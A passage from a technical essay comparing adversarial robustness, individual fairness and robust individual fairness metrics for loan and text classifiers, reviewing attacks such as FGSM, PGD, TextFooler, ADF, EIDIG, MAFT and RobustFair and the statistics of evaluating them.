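−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325.

The bound fails even though the classifier gives both inputs the same output, because the cross-entropy between two identical outputs is positive unless they give all their probability to one class.

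The opposite direction also fails, though only in more extreme cases. If the classifier gives Ana 0.9 and her copy 0.01, the cross-entropy between the two outputs is 4.15. Adding Ana's error gives a supposed limit of 4.25 on the copy's error, but that error is 4.61.

The first direction can easily be made to hold by using cross-entropy only to compare outputs with the correct label, and an ordinary distance to compare the outputs for two people. An error of at most ε then means that the correct class has a probability of at least e^(−ε). With ε = 0.105, this probability is at least 0.9 for both Ana and her copy, so it differs by at most 0.1 between them. With two classes, any ε below ln 2 (about 0.693) also keeps both probabilities above 0.5, so both get the correct decision.

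The mistake affects what the theorem covers, but it leaves the published resistance rates alone, because those count wrong and disagreeing decisions.

### With hard labels, RIF is AR and IF together

With hard labels, a tolerance below 1 and a d that ignores sensitive attributes, the three conditions on Ana's file become:

- AR: f(v + δ) = y for every δ.
- IF: f(v′ + δ) = f(v + δ) for every counterpart v′ and every δ.
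- RIF: f(v′ + δ) = y for every counterpart v′ and every δ.

On a single applicant, RIF holds exactly when AR and IF both hold. If RIF holds, all the outputs equal y. Ana's own output is then correct and all the outputs agree, so AR and IF hold. Conversely, if AR and IF hold, then for any counterpart and any change, the counterpart's label equals Ana's by IF, and Ana's equals y by AR. The counterpart's label is therefore y, so RIF holds.

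RIF also holds exactly when AR holds for every member of I(v), judged against the same y. An evaluator who has only a robustness attack can therefore measure RIF by attacking all ten of Ana's counterparts and passing her only if all ten survive. This takes up to ten times as much computation as attacking her file alone. Because the same ten files decide the result for each counterpart, all ten pass RIF or all ten fail it.

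The combination of AR and IF is no harder to satisfy with separate perturbations than with shared ones, because both versions are equivalent to RIF. But separate perturbations make the robustness test redundant. If Ana's decision must match her copy's for every pair of changes, then all of her own decisions must match one another, since each matches the same decision for the copy. The evaluator then only needs to check that the decision on Ana's unaltered file is correct. This doesn't work with shared perturbations, because one change could flip both decisions at once.

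Another way to merge the tests is to count a change of gender as an admissible perturbation. The earlier draft's notation permits this because its Δ covers both sensitive and ordinary attributes. An attack could then turn Ana's file into that of her male copy, and AR alone would require the correct decision for both.

*Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023) builds a set of perturbations on this principle. It defines a distance that gives no weight to a protected attribute and a small weight to small changes in the other features, then allows every file within a fixed distance of the original. The set includes Ana with a slightly different income and a male version of Ana, though the male version is derived from a causal model, not by editing one field. A related preprint, *Bridging Causality,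 Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Ehyaei, 2023), explains that such a merger is possible because both metrics depend on a distance that determines which inputs are comparable.

### Is a separate joint metric necessary?

One could object that, for hard labels, robust individual fairness is only a name for passing both the adversarial robustness and individual fairness tests, since the two are equivalent. An evaluator who keeps both results for each applicant can count the cases that pass both tests without a new definition or attack.

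Li and colleagues reply that evaluators don't run the tests this way in practice. Most methods for finding unfair decisions are designed not to use the correct labels, and robustness attacks work on one file at a time without checking its counterparts. Li and colleagues also argue that separate robustness and fairness rankings cannot identify the models that do well on both.

The objection is correct about the logic, and I(v) and y already appear in the older definitions. The reply is stronger on reporting, because published papers usually give an average for each test, and two averages don't determine how many applicants pass both. But a table that listed AR, IF and the share of applicants who passed both would also supply that information, so the case for RIF amounts to reporting one more easily defined number.

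### Passing IF without passing AR

Passing IF doesn't guarantee correct decisions, since the classifier that refuses everyone passes it. Dwork and colleagues point out that a classifier that is fair in their sense always exists, because any constant output passes IF.

*Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) reaches the same extreme through randomized smoothing, a robustness technique. It replaces a classifier's decision on a file with the proportion of each decision across many randomly altered copies of that file. More noise makes the result depend less on the individual. In the limit, the result is the same for everyone, which is fair under any distance metric but not very useful for classification.

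The constant classifier's AR score is the share of test applicants for whom its one answer is correct. If 80 of 100 applicants deserve approval, a bank that approves everyone scores 1 on IF and 0.80 on both AR and RIF. RIF penalises it only for the 20 applicants who should be rejected. When labels are imbalanced, a RIF score therefore means little unless it is compared with the share of the most common label.

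Yeom and Fredrikson also prove that every classifier is individually fair under some distance, since the evaluator can define the distance between two people as the distance between their outputs. A claim that a classifier is individually fair is therefore uninformative unless it specifies the distance. Yeom and Fredrikson compute the smallest distance under which a given model is fair, so that people can judge whether that distance is reasonable. For a linear model, the smallest distance within a common family weights each feature by the absolute value of its weight in the model. If a model adds 500 to the recommended loan for men, this distance places Ana and her copy 500 apart, and a reviewer can question that gap.

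### Classifiers that never read the sensitive attribute

A bank can also pass IF by deleting the gender and race columns. If the classifier reads only ordinary features and both members of a pair undergo the same change, the classifier receives identical inputs for both and returns identical outputs. Its IF score is therefore 1, and every applicant who passes AR also passes RIF, so RIF equals AR.

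With separate perturbations, the IF score can drop below 1 even though the classifier doesn't receive the attribute as input, as it did for classifier A in the twelve-applicant example. RIF still equals AR, because the counterparts' files give the classifier the same input as Ana's.

A perfect IF score here doesn't rule out discrimination, since other features can stand in for the missing one. *fAux* (Castiglione, Wu et al., 2022) describes a city that trains a model on arrest records to predict crime. Police have made more arrests in some neighbourhoods because they patrol them more. People of different races may live in different neighbourhoods, so the model can infer race from the neighbourhood without receiving it as an input.

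Another definition of fairness assumes that a person's features come from two hidden sources, one unrelated to the protected attribute and one that the attribute influences. A fair model gives identical outcomes to any two people who share the unrelated part. Under this definition, a woman's male equivalent might have a different job history or address from hers.

To test whether a prediction is unfair, Castiglione and colleagues train a second model to predict the protected attribute, such as gender, from the other features. They then compare how the classifier and the second model respond to small changes in each feature. They treat the prediction as unfair if the changes that raise the second model's estimate that a person is male also raise the classifier's score.

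fAux was tested on classifiers trained on eight synthetic datasets with a known amount of bias. The classifiers never received the protected attribute, so a test that only swapped that attribute would have passed them all. The version of fAux that rescales the two models' responses reached an average precision between 0.815 and 1.000, where 1 means that it ranked every discriminatory case above every fair one. But fAux became unreliable when the bias was weak, and at the lowest levels it was sometimes no better than guessing.

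### Passing AR without passing IF

A classifier can pass adversarial robustness (AR) on Ana's file and still fail individual fairness (IF), because AR on her file doesn't constrain decisions on anyone else's. For example, it can approve Ana under every allowed change and refuse her male copy under every one.

Li and colleagues' earlier draft gives an example in which the same change to two counterparts makes a model wrong about only one of them. A language model had to predict from a description whether a 16-year-old girl was employed. It gave the correct answer a probability of 0.878 for a girl described as Black and 0.895 for a counterpart described as belonging to two or more races. The attack replaced "Grade 10" with "Grade degree" and her age with a marker for an unknown word. The probabilities fell to 0.581 and 0.476, so the model was still right about the first girl but wrong about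 the second. The second girl had the higher probability before the attack, so the model's initial confidence did not predict which decision would stay correct. These changes were probably not harmless, since "Grade degree" means nothing and a girl's age is relevant to whether she works.

An evaluator can close this gap by adding every counterpart to the test set. If AR is 1 on the enlarged set, the classifier is always right on every member of every I(v), so IF and RIF are also 1. The guarantee weakens quickly as AR falls below 1. Suppose each person has ten counterparts, including themselves, and AR on the enlarged set is 0.9. RIF is also 0.9 if the failing files fill whole sets of ten, but it is 0 if each set contains exactly one failing file. With m counterparts per person, RIF is at least 1 − m·(1 − AR), so a dataset with many sensitive values can have a high AR and a very low RIF.

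### When the formulas leave out the correct label

Some authors define robustness without using the correct label, which makes it much more similar to individual fairness. Castiglione and colleagues write both metrics in nearly the same form: if two inputs are within a distance ε, their outputs must differ by less than δ (here a number, not a change to a file). Robustness compares the original file with any file near it, while individual fairness compares any two people.

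They still treat the two tests as having different purposes. In their account, robustness testing checks for vulnerability to anomalous or adversarial inputs, and fairness testing checks for sensitivity to protected attributes.

Neither formula contains the true label y, so a constant classifier passes both. The similarity between the metrics depends on this omission. If AR also requires the prediction to be correct, a classifier can fail it even when perturbations never change its predictions.

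This ε-δ form of individual fairness is also looser than Dwork's. With ε and δ both at 0.1, two people at distance 0.01 may have outputs 0.08 apart, whereas Dwork's condition allows a difference of at most 0.01.

Yeom and Fredrikson identify another difference in the guarantees that smoothing provides. Individual fairness places the same constraint on every input, whereas the robustness guarantee that earlier researchers derived from smoothing holds up to a threshold that varies by input. For example, the threshold may be large for an applicant far from the classifier's cutoff and almost zero for one close to it. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore had to prove their fairness result separately.

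### How many applicants can pass both tests?

For hard labels, the RIF score is the share of applicants who pass both AR and IF. It can't exceed either score, because everyone who passes both tests passes each of them. It also has a lower limit. The share who fail AR is 1 − AR and the share who fail IF is 1 − IF, so at most (1 − AR) + (1 − IF) of the applicants fail at least one test. Everyone else passes both. Therefore

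AR + IF − 1 ≤ RIF ≤ the smaller of AR and IF,

and RIF can't be below 0 if the sum on the left is negative.

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 applicants and scores 0.80 on AR and 0.70 on IF. Then 200 applicants fail AR, 300 fail IF, and RIF lies between 0.50 and 0.70. If RIF is 0.70, all 200 applicants who fail AR also fail IF, so the robustness test identifies no additional applicants. If RIF is 0.50, no applicant fails both tests, so running only one would miss every failure of the other kind.

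The three scores together determine the whole breakdown. If RIF is 0.62 in this example, then:

| Result | How to calculate the share | Applicants out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both | RIF | 620 |
| Pass AR, fail IF | AR − RIF | 180 |
| Fail AR, pass IF | IF − RIF | 80 |
| Fail both | 1 − AR − IF + RIF | 120 |

An applicant can fail the two tests through different changes, so the 120 applicants in the last row may not all be unrobust biased under a single change.

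When AR and IF add up to at least 1, the distance between the upper and lower limits on RIF equals the failure rate on the better test. If the better score is 0.95, AR and IF alone determine RIF to within 0.05. If the better score is 1, as it is for an attribute-blind classifier under shared perturbations, the limits coincide. Measuring RIF therefore adds the most information when a classifier often fails both tests.

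The limits apply to the true shares, and also to measured scores if the evaluator counts an applicant as a joint failure whenever either test recorded a failure. Scores from separate AR, IF and RIF attacks can fall outside the limits. For example, if AR is 0.80, IF is 0.70 and the RIF attack gives 0.45, at least 5% of applicants must have failures that the RIF attack found and the other two missed. If the RIF attack gives 0.75 instead, at least 5% of applicants must have fairness failures that it missed.

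## How do attacks search for failures of each metric?

Separately measured AR, IF and RIF scores can contradict one another because each attack misses a different set of failures. The failures an attack finds depend on how it chooses the next change to try. An attack with white-box access can use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the classifier's loss rises as each feature increases. The loss measures the classifier's error against a chosen label, so a change that raises the loss on the correct label pushes the decision towards a mistake.

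### Attacks that look for a wrong decision

Suppose the bank rescales every feature to between 0 and 1, and Ana has an income of 0.41, a time in her job of 0.30 and a loan size of 0.60. Her correct label is "approve". The gradient of the loss is −0.8 for income, −0.3 for time in job and +0.5 for loan size, so a lower income or a larger loan pushes the classifier towards refusing her.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every feature by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

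v_adv = v + ε·sign(∇l(y, f(v))).

With ε = 0.05, Ana's income becomes 0.36, her time in the job 0.25 and her loan 0.65. If the loss were linear, it would rise by 0.05·(0.8 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.08. FGSM needs only one gradient calculation, but the loss of a neural network curves, so the best direction at Ana's original file may be wrong a short distance away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. When a step carries a feature outside the allowed range, PGD moves it back to the edge. With steps of 0.02 and a limit of 0.05 on the change in each feature, Ana's income goes to 0.39, then 0.37, then 0.36. If the gradient for time in job changes sign along the way, PGD reverses direction on that feature, which FGSM can't do with its single step. Evaluators often run PGD from several random starting points in the range, because different starts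 can end in different places.

PGD's weakness is that its user has to choose the step size. Auto-PGD, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, starts with large steps and checks its progress at preset iterations. If the loss has not risen often enough, it halves the step size and resumes from the best input found so far. It also carries over part of the previous step, which reduces the effect of any single unusual gradient.

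In RobustFair, Li and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD on the same six-layer network, trained on the Adult census records to predict income. Each attack started from about 100 people. The network misclassified 17.2% of the 99 altered records from FGSM, 27.6% of those from PGD and 59.7% of those from Auto-PGD. The order was the same on bank-marketing data (13.0%, 17.8% and 36.7%) and on data about reoffending (3.1%, 4.6% and 6.4%). The networks did not change between attacks, so these differences come from the search. The percentages are shares of altered records, not of people, so they are not attack success rates. Auto-PGD's 3,019 errors on Adult come from at most 100 people, and one fragile decision can produce dozens of errors.

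### Is there a standard attack in 2026?

The usual reference attack for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the 2020 paper *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as safe only if the classifier withstands them all. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different loss functions, and a third looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error.

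The gradient-free attack can find misclassified images that gradient attacks miss. If a classifier is so confident that its loss barely changes around an image, the gradient is close to zero and gradient attacks stall, even if a misclassified image lies nearby. When Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to rerun published evaluations of more than 50 models, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10%. Researchers now treat AutoAttack as a minimum test, and expect anyone who proposes a defence to also design an attack aimed at it.

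AutoAttack is hard to apply to loan data. One of its loss functions uses the third-highest class score, which doesn't exist when a classifier can only "approve" or "refuse", and one of its attacks alters square patches of an image, which a loan file doesn't have. No attack is as widely accepted for tables of personal records, so each paper chooses its own. The earlier draft of the KDD paper measures AR with FGSM alone, although RobustFair had already shown that Auto-PGD finds many more errors on networks trained on the same kind of data.

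Text needs a different method because an attack can't shift a word such as "clerk" by 0.05. The best-known attack is TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin and colleagues, 2020). It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If that probability is 0.90 for Ana's full description and 0.60 without "clerk", the word's importance is 0.30. TextFooler then goes through the words from most to least important, trying synonyms that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence's meaning nearly unchanged. If a synonym changes the predicted label, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers the probability most and moves to the next word. It needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients.

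### Attacks that look for unequal treatment

A fairness attack succeeds when it finds two inputs that differ only in sensitive attributes but receive different labels. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), which searches for such pairs in two phases.

The global phase starts from people in the original data. For each person, ADF checks whether any counterpart already gets a different label. If none does, it picks the counterpart whose output differs most from the person's and computes the loss gradient for both. It changes only the non-sensitive features where the two gradients have the same sign, moving each one unit in the direction that raises both losses. It makes the same changes to the person and the counterpart, so they still differ only in the sensitive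 attribute. ADF then repeats the check on the new pair.

Pushing both people the same way can separate their decisions because they usually start at different distances from the cutoff. If Ana's approval probability is 0.60 and her male copy's is 0.52, a change that lowers both by 0.05 leaves them at 0.55 and 0.47, and only Ana is approved. A large enough push would take both below 0.5 and give them the same decision again, so small steps help.

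The worked example in the paper starts from a man in the Adult census data whose record has 13 features, all coded as numbers. Changing his gender doesn't alter the classifier's prediction. ADF's first step raises his weekly hours from 40 to 41, moves three other features by one category, and lowers the code for his native country from 100 to 99. Code 100 stands for a missing entry and the codes for real countries end at 39, so ADF resets the value to 39. The classifier now gives the man and his female counterpart different predictions.

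In the local phase, ADF searches for more discriminatory pairs near the ones it has found. It now needs to keep both decisions unchanged, so it favours features with little influence. For each feature, it adds the absolute gradients of the two files and takes the reciprocal, then scales the results into probabilities. In the example, weekly hours gets 0.612, native country 0.131, and no other feature more than 0.075. ADF draws weekly hours, changes it from 41 back to 40, and finds a second pair.

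The man in this example now has a native country that his record did not contain. In an AR attack, that change would require checking whether the correct answer had changed too, but individual fairness doesn't involve a correct answer. As long as both files change in the same way, any difference between their predictions is due to gender. The result shows that the classifier discriminates somewhere near the real data, which is weaker than showing that it discriminates against this particular man. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists the frequent failure to produce natural-looking cases as a general limit of white-box fairness tests.

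Zhang and colleagues wanted ADF to find as many discriminatory pairs as possible for retraining the network, rather than to score classifiers. An evaluator measuring an IF resistance rate needs only one failure per person. ADF's local phase starts from people for whom the global phase has already found a failure, so it multiplies the number of pairs but can't lower the resistance rate. So if one attack finds many times as many discriminatory pairs as another, an evaluator still learns little about how much their IF scores would differ.

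### Faster searches, and searches without gradients

ADF recalculates its gradients from scratch at every step. EIDIG, which Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, proposed as an improvement, reuses earlier ones. In the global phase it keeps a running total for each feature,

m ← 0.5·m + g,

where g is the new gradient, and uses the sign of m instead of the sign of g. Suppose the gradients for Ana's income over three steps are +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1. ADF would reverse direction at the third step. EIDIG's totals are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so it continues in the same direction, which can carry it past a small bump in the loss. In the local phase, where consecutive files are nearly identical, it updates the gradients only every few steps.

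The paper reports that EIDIG finds 19.11% more discriminatory pairs than the best earlier method, with a speedup of 121.49%. *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose own attack builds on EIDIG, later compared the attacks on seven datasets. It confirmed the speedup more clearly than the increase in pairs, finding no statistically significant difference between ADF and EIDIG in the number of pairs. In the RobustFair experiments, which gave each phase only ten iterations, EIDIG found 451 biased files on Adult and ADF found 2,091. Comparisons of the same two attacks can thus disagree about which is better, so a results table needs to list each attack's settings as well as its name.

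Wang and colleagues' own method, MAFT, follows EIDIG's procedure without access to the model's internals. It estimates each entry of the gradient by changing one feature by an amount h and observing the output:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h,

where eᵢ means that only feature i changes. Their illustration is the function x₁² + x₂² at the point (2, 3), where the true gradient is (4, 6). With h = 0.001, the estimate is (4.001, 6.001). For Ana, if moving her income up one band raises her approval probability from 0.57 to 0.60, the estimated gradient for income is 0.03.

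A very small h makes the estimate more exact in theory but worse in practice, because the computer rounds off the tiny difference between the two outputs. MAFT did worse than ADF when h was 0.000001 or less. Its results were stable for h between about 0.00001 and 10, and Wang and colleagues recommend 1, the smallest possible step in data made of category codes. They found that the search doesn't need accurate gradients, since its global phase uses only their signs. MAFT found 5.58% more discriminatory pairs than EIDIG but ran 15.91% more slowly.

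MAFT needs only black-box access, but it has to see probabilities. A consumer group that receives only "approved" or "refused" would see no difference between most of its queries, so it would usually estimate a gradient of zero. The number of queries can also matter to an outsider. With 12 features, MAFT needs 13 evaluations for Ana and 13 for her copy each time it recalculates the gradients. Its faster version sends them in one batch, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of queries. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of the field, describes another black-box approach, in which a program learns by trial and reward which changes tend to produce discriminatory inputs.

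### RobustFair: comparing two gradients

Searching for every kind of robust individual fairness (RIF) failure requires both the correct label and the counterparts, but none of these attacks uses both. RobustFair computes the gradient of the loss for a person and for one counterpart, with the same label for both. It then uses the signs of the two gradients to choose a search direction for each kind of failure.

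Suppose Ana's gradients are the same as before, and her male copy's are −0.6 for income, +0.2 for time in job and +0.1 for loan size. The classifier treats a long time in the job as a good sign in women and a bad one in men. The table shows how RobustFair changes each feature in both files when it searches for each outcome.

| Feature | Ana's gradient | Copy's gradient | To get unrobust fair | To get robust biased | To get unrobust biased |
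|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.8 | −0.6 | lower it | no change | no change |
| Time in job | −0.3 | +0.2 | no change | raise it | lower it |
| Loan size | +0.5 | +0.1 | raise it | no change | no change |

Lowering the income raises both applicants' losses, so the classifier may wrongly refuse both. Raising the time in the job lowers Ana's loss but raises her copy's, so the classifier may still approve her but refuse him.

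Li and colleagues note that ADF and EIDIG use nearly the same rule as RobustFair's search for unrobust fair cases. They argue that RobustFair is better suited to finding bias because it drives the two people's predictions apart. This advantage depends on how often the two gradients have opposite signs, and a later result from the same group suggests that they seldom do. In the earlier draft of the KDD paper, Li and colleagues found that counterparts usually respond to the same change in the same direction but by different amounts. In the description of the two 16-year-old girls, for example, the same two substitutions lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.30 for one girl and 0.42 for the other. If this pattern is typical, few features qualify for RobustFair's two biased searches, and ADF's method of pushing both predictions towards the cutoff is more natural.

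On Adult, RobustFair produced more biased files than ADF (9,478 compared with 2,091), but a smaller share of the files it generated were biased (66.7% of 14,209, compared with 88.4% of 2,366 for ADF). The published counts therefore don't show which of the two attacks is better.

### RIFair with gradients

RIFair, the attack in the earlier draft, adds the two files' gradients instead of comparing their signs. The evaluator first gives each file a target label. To search for a robust biased outcome, the evaluator gives Ana's file the correct label and her copy a wrong one. For an unrobust biased outcome, it swaps these targets, and for an unrobust fair outcome, it gives both files wrong labels. RIFair then adds the two gradients of the loss against these targets, finds the feature with the largest total, and writes a realistic new value for that feature into both files. It repeats this for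 a fixed number of steps.

The sum has a useful property that a simple classifier makes visible. Suppose the classifier is logistic, meaning that it turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and that its weights w on the ordinary features are the same for men and women. Let p be Ana's approval probability and p′ her copy's, and let the targets be "approve" for her and "refuse" for him. The two gradients are −(1 − p)·w and p′·w, and they add up to

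(p + p′ − 1)·w.

The sum is zero when the two probabilities average 0.5. If Ana starts at 0.90 and her copy at 0.80, the search lowers them to 0.60 and 0.40, on either side of the cutoff. Although RIFair pulls the two targets apart, in this case it does what ADF does. It brings the pair to the cutoff, where the difference between their probabilities determines whether they get different labels. If the classifier ignored gender, both would reach 0.50 together and the attack would correctly fail.

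Li and colleagues analyze such failures using two quantities, the size of the change in output per unit of perturbation and the direction of that change. Their theorem states that the change in output is the product of these two quantities and the perturbation. This follows from how they define the quantities, so it describes the unequal responses of two counterparts but doesn't explain why they differ.

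### RIFair by queries

The KDD version of RIFair works on text and needs no gradients. It first makes a counterpart by replacing the sensitive words in the description. Then it ranks the other words it could change by importance, as TextFooler does, by deleting each one and recording the effect on the output. For each important word, a language model proposes substitutes and a second model filters out those that change the meaning. Finally, RIFair chooses substitutes for the two texts separately, so Ana's description may say "lady" where her counterpart's says "feminine".

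The choice of substitutes follows one objective. With δ for the changes to the individual's text and δ′ for the changes to the counterpart's, the attack looks for the highest value of

s·D(y, f(v + δ)) + s′·D(y, f(v′ + δ′)),

where each of s and s′ is +1 or −1. A plus sign rewards errors on that text, and a minus sign rewards correct answers.

| Outcome sought | s (individual) | s′ (counterpart) |
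|---|---|---|
| Robust biased | −1 | +1 |
| Unrobust biased | +1 | −1 |
| Unrobust fair | +1 | +1 |

A high value of the unrobust fair objective doesn't guarantee that both decisions are wrong. If the errors are 0.45 for Ana and 0.95 for her copy, the objective is 1.40, although Ana's decision is still correct. Errors of 0.60 each give only 1.20, but both decisions are wrong. The evaluator therefore has to check the predicted labels.

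Li and colleagues tested how much it helps the attack to choose substitutes separately for each text, rather than put the same new words in both. Switching from shared to separate substitution raised the rate of robust biased outcomes from 7.9% to 18.0% of inputs and the rate of unrobust biased outcomes from 6.5% to 19.5%. Unrobust fair outcomes, in which both people get the same wrong answer, rose only from 22.0% to 24.7%.

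### Bias, or just different wording?

Li and colleagues take the result as evidence that separate substitution uncovers failures that shared substitution misses. But if the two texts use different words, the classifier may be reacting to those differences rather than to the sensitive attribute.

An example from Li and colleagues supports this. They give four versions of the description of the 28-year-old woman in protective services, the original and one for each kind of failure, and four of her counterpart's. One woman is Black and the other is American Indian. Four of the eight texts give the woman's sex as "Lady", and the classifier wrongly predicts an income above $50,000 for all of them. The other four say "Female", "Feminine" or "Female Gender", and the classifier correctly predicts a lower income for all of them. Each woman gets two predictions of each kind. In this example, the word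 "Lady" accounts for every error, and race for none, even in the two pairs that Li and colleagues count as biased. The texts differ in other words too, and eight texts about one job can't show what happens across the dataset, but an evaluator who saw only the label "biased" would wrongly conclude that race caused these errors.

This can happen because, with separate substitution, each of the objective's two terms depends on only one of the texts, so the attack amounts to two independent searches. To produce a robust biased outcome, it has to find a wording of the counterpart that the classifier gets wrong and a wording of Ana's description that it gets right. If the classifier was right about Ana to begin with, her original wording will do. The attack then measures how easily rewording the counterpart's text makes the classifier get it wrong, which is adversarial robustness.

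A control would separate the two explanations. The evaluator runs the same attack on two differently worded descriptions of Ana, so any difference between the decisions is due to wording alone. If the attack finds such differences on 15% of inputs, a rate of 18% for counterparts is little evidence of bias, but if it finds them on only 3%, most of the 18% would count as evidence. Li and colleagues do not report such a control. It would take little extra work, because a robustness attack on text already searches for a rewording that overturns a correct decision, which is enough for the attack to succeed on Ana paired with herself.

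Until someone runs the control, the rates with shared substitution are the safer evidence of bias, because both texts get the same new words and only the sensitive words can make the decisions differ. With shared substitution, 7.9% of inputs are robust biased and 6.5% are unrobust biased. These rates may be too low, since the shared search has fewer combinations and may miss some failures.

One could also defend separate substitution as a test of whether a classifier treats applicants consistently, since real applicants describe the same facts in their own words. A classifier that approves one and refuses another because of phrasing does have a fault, but the fault is a lack of robustness, and a bank would not fix it by rebalancing its data on race.

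The objection weakens the breakdown into kinds of failure much more than the joint score. RIF requires the correct answer on every allowed version of every counterpart's text, so a wrong answer caused by "Lady" is a failure even if it is unrelated to race. So in principle, shared and separate substitution give the same RIF score.

The ablation figures also give some evidence that the search misses failures. If Ana's original decision is correct and the attack finds an unrobust fair outcome, a robust biased outcome must also exist, because the attack could keep Ana's original wording and change only her counterpart's. Yet separate substitution found 24.7% unrobust fair outcomes and only 18.0% robust biased ones. The 6.7-point difference must come from people whom the classifier had misjudged before any change, or from robust biased failures that the search did not find.

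### How many counterparts does an attack try?

RIF covers every member of I(v), which on the Adult data means 710 combinations (2 genders, 71 ages and 5 races). For each person, RobustFair finds the counterpart with the largest total gradient and attacks that one pair. The KDD version replaces each sensitive word with a random word from a list for the same category. As written, it draws separately for each word, so a text that mentions a person's ethnicity twice could end up with two different ethnicities.

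Sampling is a reasonable way to save computation, but it can miss rare discrimination. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 7 of Ana's 709 other counterparts, and those 7 are all women over 80 of one race. One random draw has about a 1% chance of finding one of them, and the evaluator would need about 300 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A score based on a single draw per person measures how the classifier treats a typical counterpart, whereas RIF depends on the worst-treated one.

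The older fairness attacks check counterparts more thoroughly. ADF and MAFT compare a person with every combination of sensitive values before they change anything, and again after each change. The text of the ADF paper describes this full check, but its printed procedure changes one sensitive attribute at a time. On Adult, that would cover 1 + 70 + 4 = 75 other counterparts and skip the remaining 634, such as a man of another race and a different age. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) presents DICE, an attack that does more than check whether any counterpart is treated differently. It groups the counterparts by the scores the network gives them and searches for the people whose counterparts fall into the most groups.

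Covering every counterpart takes little compute on tables and much more on text. A small network can process 710 rows in one batch, and the datasets in the MAFT experiments group age into stages of life, which reduces the number of counterparts. With nine age groups, for example, Adult would have 90 counterparts per person. A text attack that needs 500 queries per description would need 355,000 queries per test person to attack all 710 descriptions separately.

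Evaluators could save queries by checking the unchanged descriptions of all 710 counterparts and attacking only those with the lowest probability for the correct label, but this would have missed the failure in the example of the two 16-year-old girls, where the decision flipped for the girl with the higher initial probability. It is probably better to attack some counterparts with low probability and others chosen at random. Evaluators should then report how many counterparts the attack tried per person along with the score, because this number affects the result as much as the choice of attack does.

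### An attack can only lower the limit

If an attack finds real failures on a share a of the test inputs, the true resistance rate is at most 1 − a. A better attack, a larger query budget or a wider choice of counterparts can lower this limit but never raise it. With several attacks, an evaluator gets the lowest limit by counting an input as failed if any attack succeeded, as AutoAttack does. Suppose one attack breaks 300 of 1,000 applications and a second breaks 250, including 150 that the first also broke. Separately, the attacks give limits of 0.70 and 0.75, but together they break 400 applications, so the true rate is at most 0.60.

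A fairness test can find far fewer failures than a classifier has. On the same networks, MAFT found more than 14 times as many discriminatory pairs as AEQUITAS, an earlier black-box method that tends to repeat searches that have already succeeded. These are counts of pairs, not of people.

The earlier draft of the KDD paper contains a more direct case. Using FGSM, Li and colleagues found wrong decisions by the language model BERT on 26.6% of inputs. Using RIFair, they found wrong decisions on only 2.4% and failures of any kind on 22.9%. Every AR failure is also a RIF failure, so if both attacks allowed the same changes, at least 26.6% of inputs fail RIF and the reported 22.9% is too low. The draft's results for a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network, show the same contradiction with a much smaller gap, 98.6% for FGSM and 98.3% for RIFair's joint search. The attacks may not have allowed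 the same changes, since FGSM shifts all features at once and RIFair replaces single features with realistic values. In that case, the AR and RIF figures come from different tests, and no theorem connects them.

The rule also assumes that the failures are real. If an attack makes changes that alter the correct answer, such as "Grade degree" or a missing age, it counts some correct decisions as errors, and the measured resistance can fall below the true resistance.

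Comparing upper limits doesn't show which classifier has the higher true rate either. If classifier A has a measured resistance of 0.70 and B has 0.65, A's true rate could still be 0.40 and B's 0.60. This happens in practice when A's design obstructs the attack used, for example by flattening A's gradients. A ranking is more believable if several attacks that work in different ways all produce it.

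## Do the three metrics rank real classifiers differently?

The published rankings differ by metric. But changing the attack can reorder classifiers as much as changing the metric, and some gaps between classifiers are too small to support any ranking. Nearly all the evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who ranked one set of classifiers in the KDD paper and another in its earlier draft.

The KDD paper tested four text encoders, which are language models that read a passage and output a class, on four datasets. Bias in Bios contains short professional biographies, and the classifier predicts the person's occupation. Jigsaw contains toxic and harmless online comments, and SST-2 contains positive and negative sentences from film reviews. The fourth is the Adult census data, rewritten as sentences.

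The average resistance rates were 0.709 for adversarial robustness, 0.974 for individual fairness and 0.588 for robust individual fairness. The three metrics ranked the encoders differently. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that testing robustness and fairness separately cannot identify a model that is both robust and fair.

However, the four encoders' AR scores all lie between 0.700 and 0.717, and their IF scores between 0.971 and 0.977. Li and colleagues don't report error bars, the number of training runs or the test-set size. If the test set had 1,000 inputs, sampling error could move each AR score by about 0.028 in either direction, more than the gap between the best and worst encoders. With a separate sample for each encoder, it would take about 5,500 inputs per encoder to distinguish 0.700 from 0.717, and almost 50,000 to distinguish encoders ranked next to each other. An evaluator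 needs fewer if she tests all the encoders on the same inputs and compares their results input by input.

Four models are also too few to show much about rankings. Two unrelated orderings of four models differ 23 times in 24. The KDD rankings could therefore reflect real disagreement between the metrics, or a little noise among four encoders that are about equally good.

### Failures that the separate attacks missed

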